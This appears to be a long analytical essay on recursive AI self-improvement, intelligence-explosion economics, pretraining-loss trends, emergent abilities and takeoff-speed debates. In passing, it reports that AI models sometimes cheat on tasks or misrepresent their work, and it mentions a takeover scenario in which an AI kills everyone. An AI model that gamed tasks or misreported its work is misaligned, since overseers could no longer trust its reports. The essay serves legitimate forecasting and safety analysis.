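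Other estimates are much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates for pretraining of 1.5-fold a year at small scale, 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models, and 3-fold from an earlier study of language models. A recent estimate for all of model development, including post-training, is 10-fold a year. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli prefers to measure how cheaply a finished model runs, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. The computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen about 3.2-fold a year.

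The table divides each of these rates by the growth of research staff at leading laboratories, which Tadepalli puts at about 2.4-fold a year. The periods don't match exactly, so the results are rough.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where it comes from | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | pretraining, small scale | 0.5 |
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han's small models | 0.7 |
| 2.5-fold | pretraining, leading models | 1.1 |
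| 3-fold | pretraining, earlier study | 1.3 |
| 3.2-fold | running a finished model | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | whole development process | 2.7 |

The lowest figures come from small models, which would make sense if many methods help only at large scale. The 10-fold estimate covers the most kinds of progress, but Davidson suspects that companies get figures that high by comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power.

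If Patel and Han are right about data, a further question is whether AI can keep producing better data without more chips. Cunningham and his co-authors think filtering existing text gives companies a one-time gain. Building new practice problems for reinforcement learning looks more promising, because AI could design them itself.

### What 49 per cent means

Tadepalli combines the uncertain inputs in one calculation. He sets two conditions for an explosion, one on efficiency and one on capability. Each has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

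He pools four estimates of efficiency growth into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of cumulative research gives returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At the central estimate, doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep progress going at the same rate.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of task that an AI completes in 50 per cent of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power, so software alone would double it every 285 days.

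He then estimates how much work a longer horizon automates. In METR's collection of 96 tasks, tasks become rarer in a regular way as they get longer. If all of AI research follows the same pattern, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. After allowing for growing research effort and for the way the remaining tasks slow the others, he estimates capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

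The central estimate of 3.45 seems comfortably high, but it depends on strong assumptions. In particular, Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, but GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that take experienced researchers about as long. Tasks that take people the same time can evidently differ a lot in difficulty for AI. If the harder tasks also hold up the rest of the work, a growing time horizon overstates how quickly AI is removing the bottleneck.

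To see how the errors combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from the ranges he considered plausible. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Only efficiency fell short in 37 per cent, only capability in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as even odds of an explosion. He chose the ranges to span the published estimates, not to reflect how likely each value is. The data also come from research done mainly by people, and the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. The share is near one half because the lower of the two returns has a median of 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold. A modest error in the same direction across all the estimates, such as the bias from growing training runs, could therefore change the share substantially.

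The calculation is more useful for deciding what to measure. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. A company would therefore reduce the uncertainty more by publishing careful measurements of how much cheaper its models have become to run, for the same quality of work, than by publishing another count of automated tasks.

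### Fifteen per cent for each point

All the estimates of r concern a future in which AI does the research. Cunningham and his co-authors also estimate the loop gain in the present. They multiply three quantities:

- the returns to research, r
- the percentage rise in research effort for each point of AI capability
- the number of points of capability that better algorithms produce

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power, they find that the index rises by about 4.5 points each time computing power doubles, or about 6.5 points each time it grows by a factor of e (2.72). They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index as much as doubling computing power.

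When r is 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration only if doubling efficiency more than doubles research effort. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5 = 0.154 on a logarithmic scale, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

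Cunningham and his co-authors estimate the actual figure by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Studies from that time found no clear benefit to engineers, and one found that AI slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In between, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is (ln 4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point. The loop gain is then 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

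The authors think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which were also self-reported. But the result depends just as much on r, which the authors assume is 1. The table shows the loop gain with other published values.

| Returns to research, r | Loop gain if AI doubles productivity | Loop gain if AI quadruples it |
|---|---|---|
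| 0.83 (computer chess) | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 1.00 (Cunningham and co-authors) | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 1.26 (computer vision) | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 1.89 (language models) | 0.53 | 1.06 |

So the loop isn't yet amplifying itself in any case except the one that combines the highest r with the most generous account of productivity.

Even the figures in the middle column may be too high, because they equate gains in engineers' productivity with gains in research effort, which also depends on computing power. If labour accounts for a third of research costs, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research effort by only about 60 per cent, and with r at 1 the loop gain falls to 0.19.

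However, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average gain is still 9 per cent per point, but the gain over the last 4 points is 17 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors expect that the gain per point has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Nobody has yet measured the increase in productivity between two successive models, but a laboratory could do so by randomly assigning teams to use the older or the newer one.

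### What the laboratories report

Laboratories have published many figures on automation, but few measure the strength of the feedback loop. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development in August 2026. The company based this figure on a catalogue of 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time spent on it and rating how far AI had automated it. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining work is mostly routine work that AI will soon take over or mostly judgement that everything else depends on.

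Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but its staff estimated a fourfold gain in their productivity, and the technical workers in METR's survey estimated a gain of no more than twofold. Some of the extra code probably does work that nobody would have bothered with before. OpenAI's 100-fold shift of computing power to coding agents is better evidence that agents are useful, because that computing power could have run experiments instead, but it measures the computing power used by agents rather than what they discovered.

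There is some evidence about the quality of AI's research. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Models from 2025 chose better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. An automated system has also generated ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though Chan and colleagues point out that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

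However, models still do poorly on complicated debugging, even though they beat people who have spent 8 to 40 hours on pure optimisation problems. They also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, so people have to check their results. Owen and Bye also found agents weak at invention. This uneven record fits the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and his co-authors describe, in which AI speeds up the parts of research that a computer can score.

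### Agents that rewrite themselves

Researchers can observe a whole feedback loop in small experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, an agent from the archive changes its own code. The system tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it works. The language model inside the agents stays the same. Over 80 rounds, the best score on the bug-repair test SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent, an average of less than half a percentage point per round.

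Self-improvement compounds only if each gain makes the next one easier to find. An agent's rising score isn't enough to show that this is happening. *What Improves, Who Drives It* distinguishes an agent from its *improver*, the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and selects which to keep. An improver that never gets better can still produce a long series of better agents, just as a human engineer can.

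The Darwin Gödel Machine paper partly tested this by including a version in which the improved agents took no part in making further improvements. That version did worse, so the better agents seem to have been somewhat better improvers as well. This makes sense, since the task was programming and the agents improved by being reprogrammed. A more direct test would give the first and last agents the same unfamiliar system to improve, with the same budget. If the first agent raised the system's score by 10 points and the last raised it by 15, the difference would be a measure of the feedback.

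Runs like these tend to level off, which Cunningham and his co-authors describe as a common observation about AI that optimises algorithms on its own. In separate work with Manish Shetty, Cunningham compares it to picking apples. An agent can only reach apples up to a certain height, so enough copies of it will quickly pick all the apples within reach and then get no more, however long they continue.

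Gains could still compound between generations of models. Suppose one model's agents improve a training program by 8 per cent in the first round, then by 4, 2, 1 and so on, levelling off at a total of about 16. If a company uses the improved program to train a model with more capable agents, they might add another 20 before levelling off, and the next generation 25. Each generation's improvements level off, but at a higher total than the last. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't show whether this happens, because its language model never changes. Finding out would require training new models on the results, which is expensive, and at the frontier only companies with large amounts of computing power can do it.

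### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

The most striking new evidence comes from one of those companies, OpenAI. In November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. *Pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

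Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among. It had been falling by about 2 per cent a year, then began falling by about 14 per cent a year. Researchers normally need ever larger increases in computing power to get the same drop in loss, so a faster fall is surprising. One possible explanation is that AI agents are helping to improve the training methods.

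A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and caught up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis to beat. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas already worked out, and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit.

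The earlier part of the record supports this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which makes that period a poor baseline. Since GPT-3.5, a period that includes both the stall and the recovery, the loss has fallen by an average of roughly 0.04 to 0.05 a year. The recent pace is three to four times that average, which is still fast but well short of seven times.

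The timing also weakens the case that AI started the acceleration. A model released in February or March 2026 would have needed months of training, so any help came from the agents of 2025. At Anthropic, AI was completing only 1 per cent of research and development work under high-level supervision as late as March 2026. OpenAI may have been further ahead, and agents can speed up research even under close supervision. But AI seems more likely to have contributed to the later part of the fall, when OpenAI was giving far more computing power to coding agents. If the backlog explains most of it, the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up the old ideas.

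Part of the change could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, long before February 2026, so it can't explain a break at that date. Mowshowitz also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, but doubts that the acceleration is one. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small.

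Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. On a measure of capability, however, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) makes a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all.

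Kaplan also published Anthropic's own loss curve, which falls over time as well. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the curve ends with three unreleased models, and the one from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2. According to the same report, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than people tend to assume. If so, much of the company's progress probably came from better methods and data, which AI researchers could improve without more chips.

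Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor a second index, MCI, shows the break we would expect if OpenAI's models had really begun to improve several times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers suggested in December that models may differ in how well they use additional output. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while the indices reward reasoning at length and getting the answer right. A model that predicts much better might therefore gain less from long reasoning than its loss suggests, though METR offers this only as a hypothesis.

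Capability scores did speed up earlier, and the reason is also in dispute. Epoch AI found an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared, when companies were using more reinforcement learning and letting models think for longer. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) breaks the trend down by company and finds that the pace roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. People attributed the change at OpenAI to reasoning models, since agents were not yet good enough to help much with research. Many now attribute the change at Anthropic to coding agents, but Anthropic could just as well have gotten the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

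Anthropic's later models give the other side some support. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's capability scores and finds that the data fit quite well with a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. A one-off benefit from a larger model would explain the jump but not the steeper trend. However, the steeper trend is based on only a few models. If coding agents caused it, the trend in OpenAI's capability scores should also have steepened a second time, since its researchers rely on such agents too.

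## Do jumps in test scores show jumps in capability?

The capability scores behind these trend lines come from tests, and a score can jump because of how a test awards marks. Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, when language models seemed to acquire some abilities suddenly.

### Abilities that appeared from nowhere

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collects dozens of examples. Typically, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain scale, and then did much better. One striking example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands what a word means in a sentence. The largest GPT-3 model failed it, and its developers suspected a flaw in the model's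 design. A Google model with the same general design later passed, using about eight times as much computation.

Wei and colleagues compared these jumps to phase transitions in physics, but they also noticed that many of the tests gave no credit for a partly correct answer. On six of the tasks, the models' loss was already improving at sizes where their scores were still near chance.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gives a general reason to doubt that jumps in test scores show jumps in capability. As with a task that has many steps, the score for a long answer can jump while accuracy on each token rises smoothly, because every token has to be right.

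Three-digit addition is a good example. The first two columns of the table give results for GPT-3 models from the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). The last column is a calculation that assumes a four-digit answer with independent errors.

| Parameters | Answers fully right | Implied share of digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
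| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

The gain in correct whole answers per doubling of model size rises from 6 percentage points to 19, while the gain in correct digits falls from 19 points to 11. Progress across the same three models therefore speeds up on one measure and slows down on the other. There is no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so these figures don't show how abrupt the increase was.

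Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used a larger set of questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of marking. They also made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

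This shows that the scoring method can create a jump, but not that it created all of them. Counting wrong tokens is also a strange way to measure arithmetic. Berti and colleagues point out that a model answering 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. A few tasks, such as translating French into English, also showed jumps even under metrics that gave partial credit.

### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

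Later work has found abrupt changes that are harder to attribute to how tests are scored. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models of three sizes through training. On some tests, their scores stayed near chance until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and then rose. The threshold remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the right answer. If this holds in general, some abilities could still appear suddenly when loss falls smoothly, or when it falls fast, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

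Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the text, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Validation loss, a continuous measure, showed the same threshold.

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures of a model, including its vocabulary and word length, changed abruptly at the same time. One badly chosen metric couldn't explain that, but small models may not be a good guide to large ones.

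Chance also affects whether a model gains a capability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) taught small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each model size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting state and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The split remained when they used a continuous measure of error.

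As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Suppose 30 per cent of runs succeed at one size and 70 per cent at the next. A company that trains one model of each size then has a 49 per cent chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which would look like a breakthrough, and a 9 per cent chance of seeing the ability disappear. The jump is real for that company's models even though the odds of success rose gradually.

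However, the odds didn't always change smoothly. Successful runs first appeared quite suddenly, once the models had three layers, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. The models had to be larger still before most runs succeeded, so someone who trained only one model of each size would put the threshold too high.

These results are compatible with Sun and Wang's finding, also in the survey, that none of 12 benchmarks shows a sharp transition across more than 5,700 public models. Those models differ in design, data and training, so even if each acquired an ability abruptly, they would do so at different sizes and the average score would rise gradually.

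These experiments show that particular skills can appear abruptly, but none of them measured the pace of AI research. A sudden gain in a skill affects the feedback loop only if AI research depends on that skill.

### A hundred steps in a row

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute is partly about what a score shows about actual mastery of a task. All-or-nothing marking may be the right way to judge whether a network can finish a task, even if it is a poor way to study how the network learns.

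Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out the arithmetic for long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability q, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability q^t. The length of task that it completes half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(q)

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed half the time | Average attempts per success at 100 steps |
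|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 | 169 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 1.1 |

The last improvement, from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability, adds less than a percentage point but lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long. When errors are rare, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H. In this model, METR's time horizon will keep doubling steadily as long as the error rate keeps halving at the same pace. Scores on a test of single steps might then rise from 99 to 99.5 to 99.75 per cent, which would look as if progress were running out.

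Real agents don't fit the two assumptions exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models got the first step right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one's accuracy fell below 50 per cent within 15 steps. Errors became more frequent as the task went on, and the models made more mistakes when the researchers planted false totals in the record of earlier steps.

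Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps in one go, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. A change of method can therefore abruptly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete.

Learning to repair mistakes could do the same. An agent that makes an error on 1 per cent of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors performs like an agent that is 99.9 per cent reliable at each step. These repairs raise its success rate over 100 steps from 37 to 90 per cent.

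### When all-or-nothing marking is fair

Schaeffer and colleagues would attribute the climb from 0.6 to 90 per cent to the all-or-nothing metric. But success in research is often all-or-nothing too. One serious bug in a training program can make the results useless, however good the rest of the code is.

Suppose a research project has 100 steps and takes a person 40 hours, while checking an agent's attempt takes one hour and always reveals whether it worked. If the agent is 95 per cent reliable on each step, a person would spend an average of 169 hours checking attempts for each finished project, so doing the work by hand is quicker. The agent starts to save time at about 96.4 per cent. At 99 per cent, a finished project takes 2.7 hours of human time, and one person can complete about 15 times as many as before.

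This affects the loop gain, which depends on how strongly research output responds to better AI. In this example, improving the agents adds nothing to output until they reach 96.4 per cent reliability. Just above that level, cutting the error rate by 1 per cent raises output by 3.7 per cent. The same cut raises output by 1 per cent at 99 per cent reliability, and by only 0.1 per cent at 99.9 per cent. A smooth improvement in reliability could therefore raise the loop gain above 1 for a while before it falls back.

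A real laboratory would probably see a gentler change. People can often use an unfinished project, and where a computer can check the results, 168 failures may use up only computing power, so agents become useful at much lower reliability. If human reviewers must do all the checking and fall behind, Burtsev's χ drops and the laboratory gets less out of its better agents.

Projects also vary in length. Suppose their lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 step to 10,000. Each tenfold fall in the error rate then makes roughly another quarter of them feasible, so the number of feasible projects rises gradually. A sharp rise in research output would require many valuable projects to be about the same length, or a few long ones to be delaying all the others.

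### Which conclusions survive a change of scale

Tests are only one source of this problem. Even if everyone agreed which of two AI systems was more intelligent, they would still have to decide how to express the difference as a number.

Ord notes that the improvement of chess programs, which people sometimes call linear, could equally well be called exponential. The Elo scale used for chess ratings is logarithmic, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating rises in a straight line, while its odds grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Genewein and colleagues see the same uncertainty in AI generally, where capabilities might grow linearly, exponentially or anything in between if computing power keeps growing exponentially.

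Whether progress shows a singularity can also depend on the measure used. Suppose a machine makes an error on 1 per cent of steps, and that rate falls linearly to zero over ten years.

| Year | Error rate | Average steps between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0 | infinite |

The last column follows Ȧ = A²/1000, a power law with a growth exponent of 2. It has a finite-time singularity in year ten, but the machine simply reaches 100 per cent reliability that year. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a *coordinate singularity*. The first mathematical description of a black hole had infinities at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that these infinities came from the choice of coordinates.

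METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of any length of the kinds in METR's collection. Ord points out that such a system might still be poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas. He also doubts that a rising horizon would by itself shorten the generation time, because the horizon measures how long a system can keep working, not how fast it works.

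| Claim | Does it survive a change of scale? |
|---|---|
| One system is more capable than another | yes |
| Capability has stopped rising | yes |
| Capability went from one level to another with nothing in between | yes, on any continuous scale |
| Capability becomes infinite on a certain date | only if neither scale can go to infinity without the other |
| Growth is linear, exponential or super-exponential | no |
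| This year's gain was bigger than last year's | no |

Ord calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either one grows without limit, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if one has a singularity, the other has one on the same date. Reliability and the time between failures are not similar, because the time between failures can grow without limit but reliability can't go above 100 per cent.

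The condition for a self-amplifying loop also stays the same if only the capability scale changes, because the unit of capability cancels. So a steeper line on a chart of capability scores is weaker evidence than it looks, while a measurement of how much a better model speeds up research doesn't depend on the chart's scale.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Measures can also diverge because they cover different abilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a narrow acceleration in which algorithms improve faster and faster while the broad capabilities that most of the economy needs may lag behind.

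Whether the acceleration reaches broad capabilities depends on what Cunningham and his co-authors call the passthrough, the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1 per cent. The growth rate of broad capability equals the passthrough times the growth rate of A, so it increases only if the growth rate of A rises faster than the passthrough falls.

If the feedback loops have a total strength of p, the growth rate of A changes in proportion to A^(p−1). Let z be the power of A with which the passthrough changes, which Cunningham and his co-authors call a *superelasticity*. Broad capabilities then accelerate if

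p + z > 1

With p = 1.2, each doubling of A raises A's growth rate by 15 per cent. If z is −0.1, the passthrough falls by 7 per cent per doubling, and growth in broad capability still speeds up. If z is −0.3, the passthrough falls by 19 per cent per doubling, and growth in broad capability slows down even though the algorithms are improving faster and faster.

The passthrough might fall because AI can learn to optimise algorithms from automatically marked tests, but lacks the data to learn other practical work. It could also rise if skills acquired in research carry over to other fields. Cunningham and his co-authors admit that the division is too clean, and expect a narrow acceleration to include mathematics and much of programming. Genewein and colleagues give examples from 2026 that fit this pattern. AI has produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line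 program into another programming language in under two weeks.

Whether broad capabilities are accelerating depends on the scale used to measure them. The condition for the loop itself doesn't depend on the scale, because its units cancel, but broad capability is the end result and its units remain. Growth that accelerates on one scale might slow down on a logarithmic one. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest measuring broad capability by its economic value, which fixes the scale by convention. "Broad capabilities are accelerating" then means that the value of what AI produces is growing at a rising percentage rate.

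### Chimpanzees, humans and world output

The best-known argument over whether AI will take off suddenly is also about which quantity to measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces it to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued against Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would arrive gradually, like farming or industry. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later argued for a gradual takeoff too, and proposed calling takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

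Doubling in four years means growth of 19 per cent a year, about six times the recent pace, so Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. He expects a slow takeoff because an AI that could transform the world should have a slightly worse predecessor that could transform it almost as much. Someone would already have built that predecessor and made money from it. The world would therefore have changed a great deal before extremely powerful AI arrived.

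Yudkowsky agrees that there will be predecessors but doubts they will have nearly as much effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these weren't slightly slower aeroplanes. He also thinks regulation and slow institutions will keep weaker AI from doing much for the economy. A sufficiently capable AI could get round these obstacles, so he expects world output to stay near its trend until an AI kills everyone.

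Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly all the machinery of the human brain, but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection favoured skills like making hand axes and outwitting rivals, yet the resulting brains could also do physics and build nuclear reactors. He concludes that somewhere among the possible designs for a mind, a small change brings a huge gain in generality.

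Christiano replies that evolution didn't select for technological ability. He argues that a process tends to improve steadily at whatever it selects for, while other traits can change abruptly as a side effect. AI companies do select for usefulness, so if generality is useful, they should find weak forms of it early and improve them step by step. Yudkowsky thinks this explains the path evolution took, but that there are still places where small changes in design produce large gains in capability, and a company could also find one by accident.

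The chimpanzee example shows that a small change in design can have an enormous effect, but one case doesn't tell us how often such changes occur when developers measure usefulness at every stage. So far, language models fit Christiano's picture better. They were writing most of Anthropic's code while they were still weak at invention, so AI that is mediocre at research is already making a difference before AI that is excellent at it has arrived. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who expected something similar and disputes only how long the interval between the two will last. A small change in design could still take AI from mediocre to excellent and have very large effects, as a small change in k can in a chain reaction near k = 1.

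Continuous progress is not much comfort if it is fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In the forecast it discusses, Tom Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. Christiano himself gives about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

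World output may also be the wrong quantity for settling the argument, because it depends on broad capabilities, while the feedback loop runs on narrow ones. If the passthrough from narrow to broad capabilities is small, a laboratory could improve its algorithms smoothly and at an accelerating rate for several years without the economy growing much faster. If AI then became good enough at the remaining work, output would surge. The economic data would look close to Yudkowsky's sudden break even though the laboratory's records showed the steady climb that Christiano expects.

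## Could a transition be seen coming?

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot forecast a singularity in world population on 13 November 2026. That date has passed without one, and the world has about 8.3 billion people.

Their hyperbola fitted the previous two thousand years well because population growth had long reinforced itself. More people came up with more ideas, and better technology then kept more people alive. Michael Kremer's equations for this loop, which Ord describes, produce hyperbolic growth in both population and technology. The fit lasted for a generation after the forecast. A hyperbola that starts from the 3.0 billion people of 1960 and has the same singularity gives 5.5 billion for 1990, close to the true figure of 5.3 billion, but it gives 12 billion for 2010, when there were 7 billion.

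The forecast failed because people had fewer children as they became richer and better educated, so better technology stopped producing faster population growth. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. By 1990 it had fallen to about 1.7 per cent, whereas the hyperbola required 2.7 per cent. Someone watching the growth rate could therefore have seen the forecast failing while the total population was still close to the curve. But the two thousand years of data before the change contained no sign of it, because it was caused by something the equation left out.

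### When improvements arrive at random

Even if a growth law holds, the date of the transition depends partly on chance. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* replaces smooth growth with improvements that arrive one at a time. Each improvement multiplies the technology level A by some factor, and the average number of arrivals per month is proportional to A^(p−1), where p is the growth exponent. If p is 1.39 and each improvement doubles A, each average wait is 76 per cent of the one before. The actual waits vary randomly around these averages, like the gaps between clicks of a Geiger counter.

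Randomness does not change the threshold. The average waits form a geometric series, which has a finite sum exactly when p is above 1. In that case the model is certain to reach a singularity, and otherwise it never does. This holds even if the improvements differ in size, as long as they are positive and independent.

The date, however, becomes a probability distribution. The table uses p = 1.39 and Chan and colleagues' starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. With these values, the smooth equation gives a single date, 16.7 months from the start.

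| Each improvement multiplies A by | Average months to the singularity | 90 per cent range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost zero |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

The date of a transition is much harder to predict when progress comes from a few large improvements than from hundreds of small ones, whose random delays average out. Much of the uncertainty comes from the early waits, which are the longest. If every improvement is a doubling, the first wait accounts for 42 per cent of the variance, so one slow breakthrough can delay the whole transition.

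As the date approaches, the forecast range narrows in months but not in proportion to the time left, because the process remaining after each improvement is a faster copy of the original. When each improvement is a doubling, the 90 per cent range for the remaining time always runs from about half to 1.7 times its average. An average of 19 months gives a range of roughly 10 to 32 months, and an average of 2 months gives 1 to 3.4 months.

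Suppose a government needs twelve months to put safeguards in place and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing before the singularity. It has to start while the average doubling still takes at least 5.6 months. In the example, doublings take only 4.5 months when AI takes over all the research, so starting then would be too late to have that chance.

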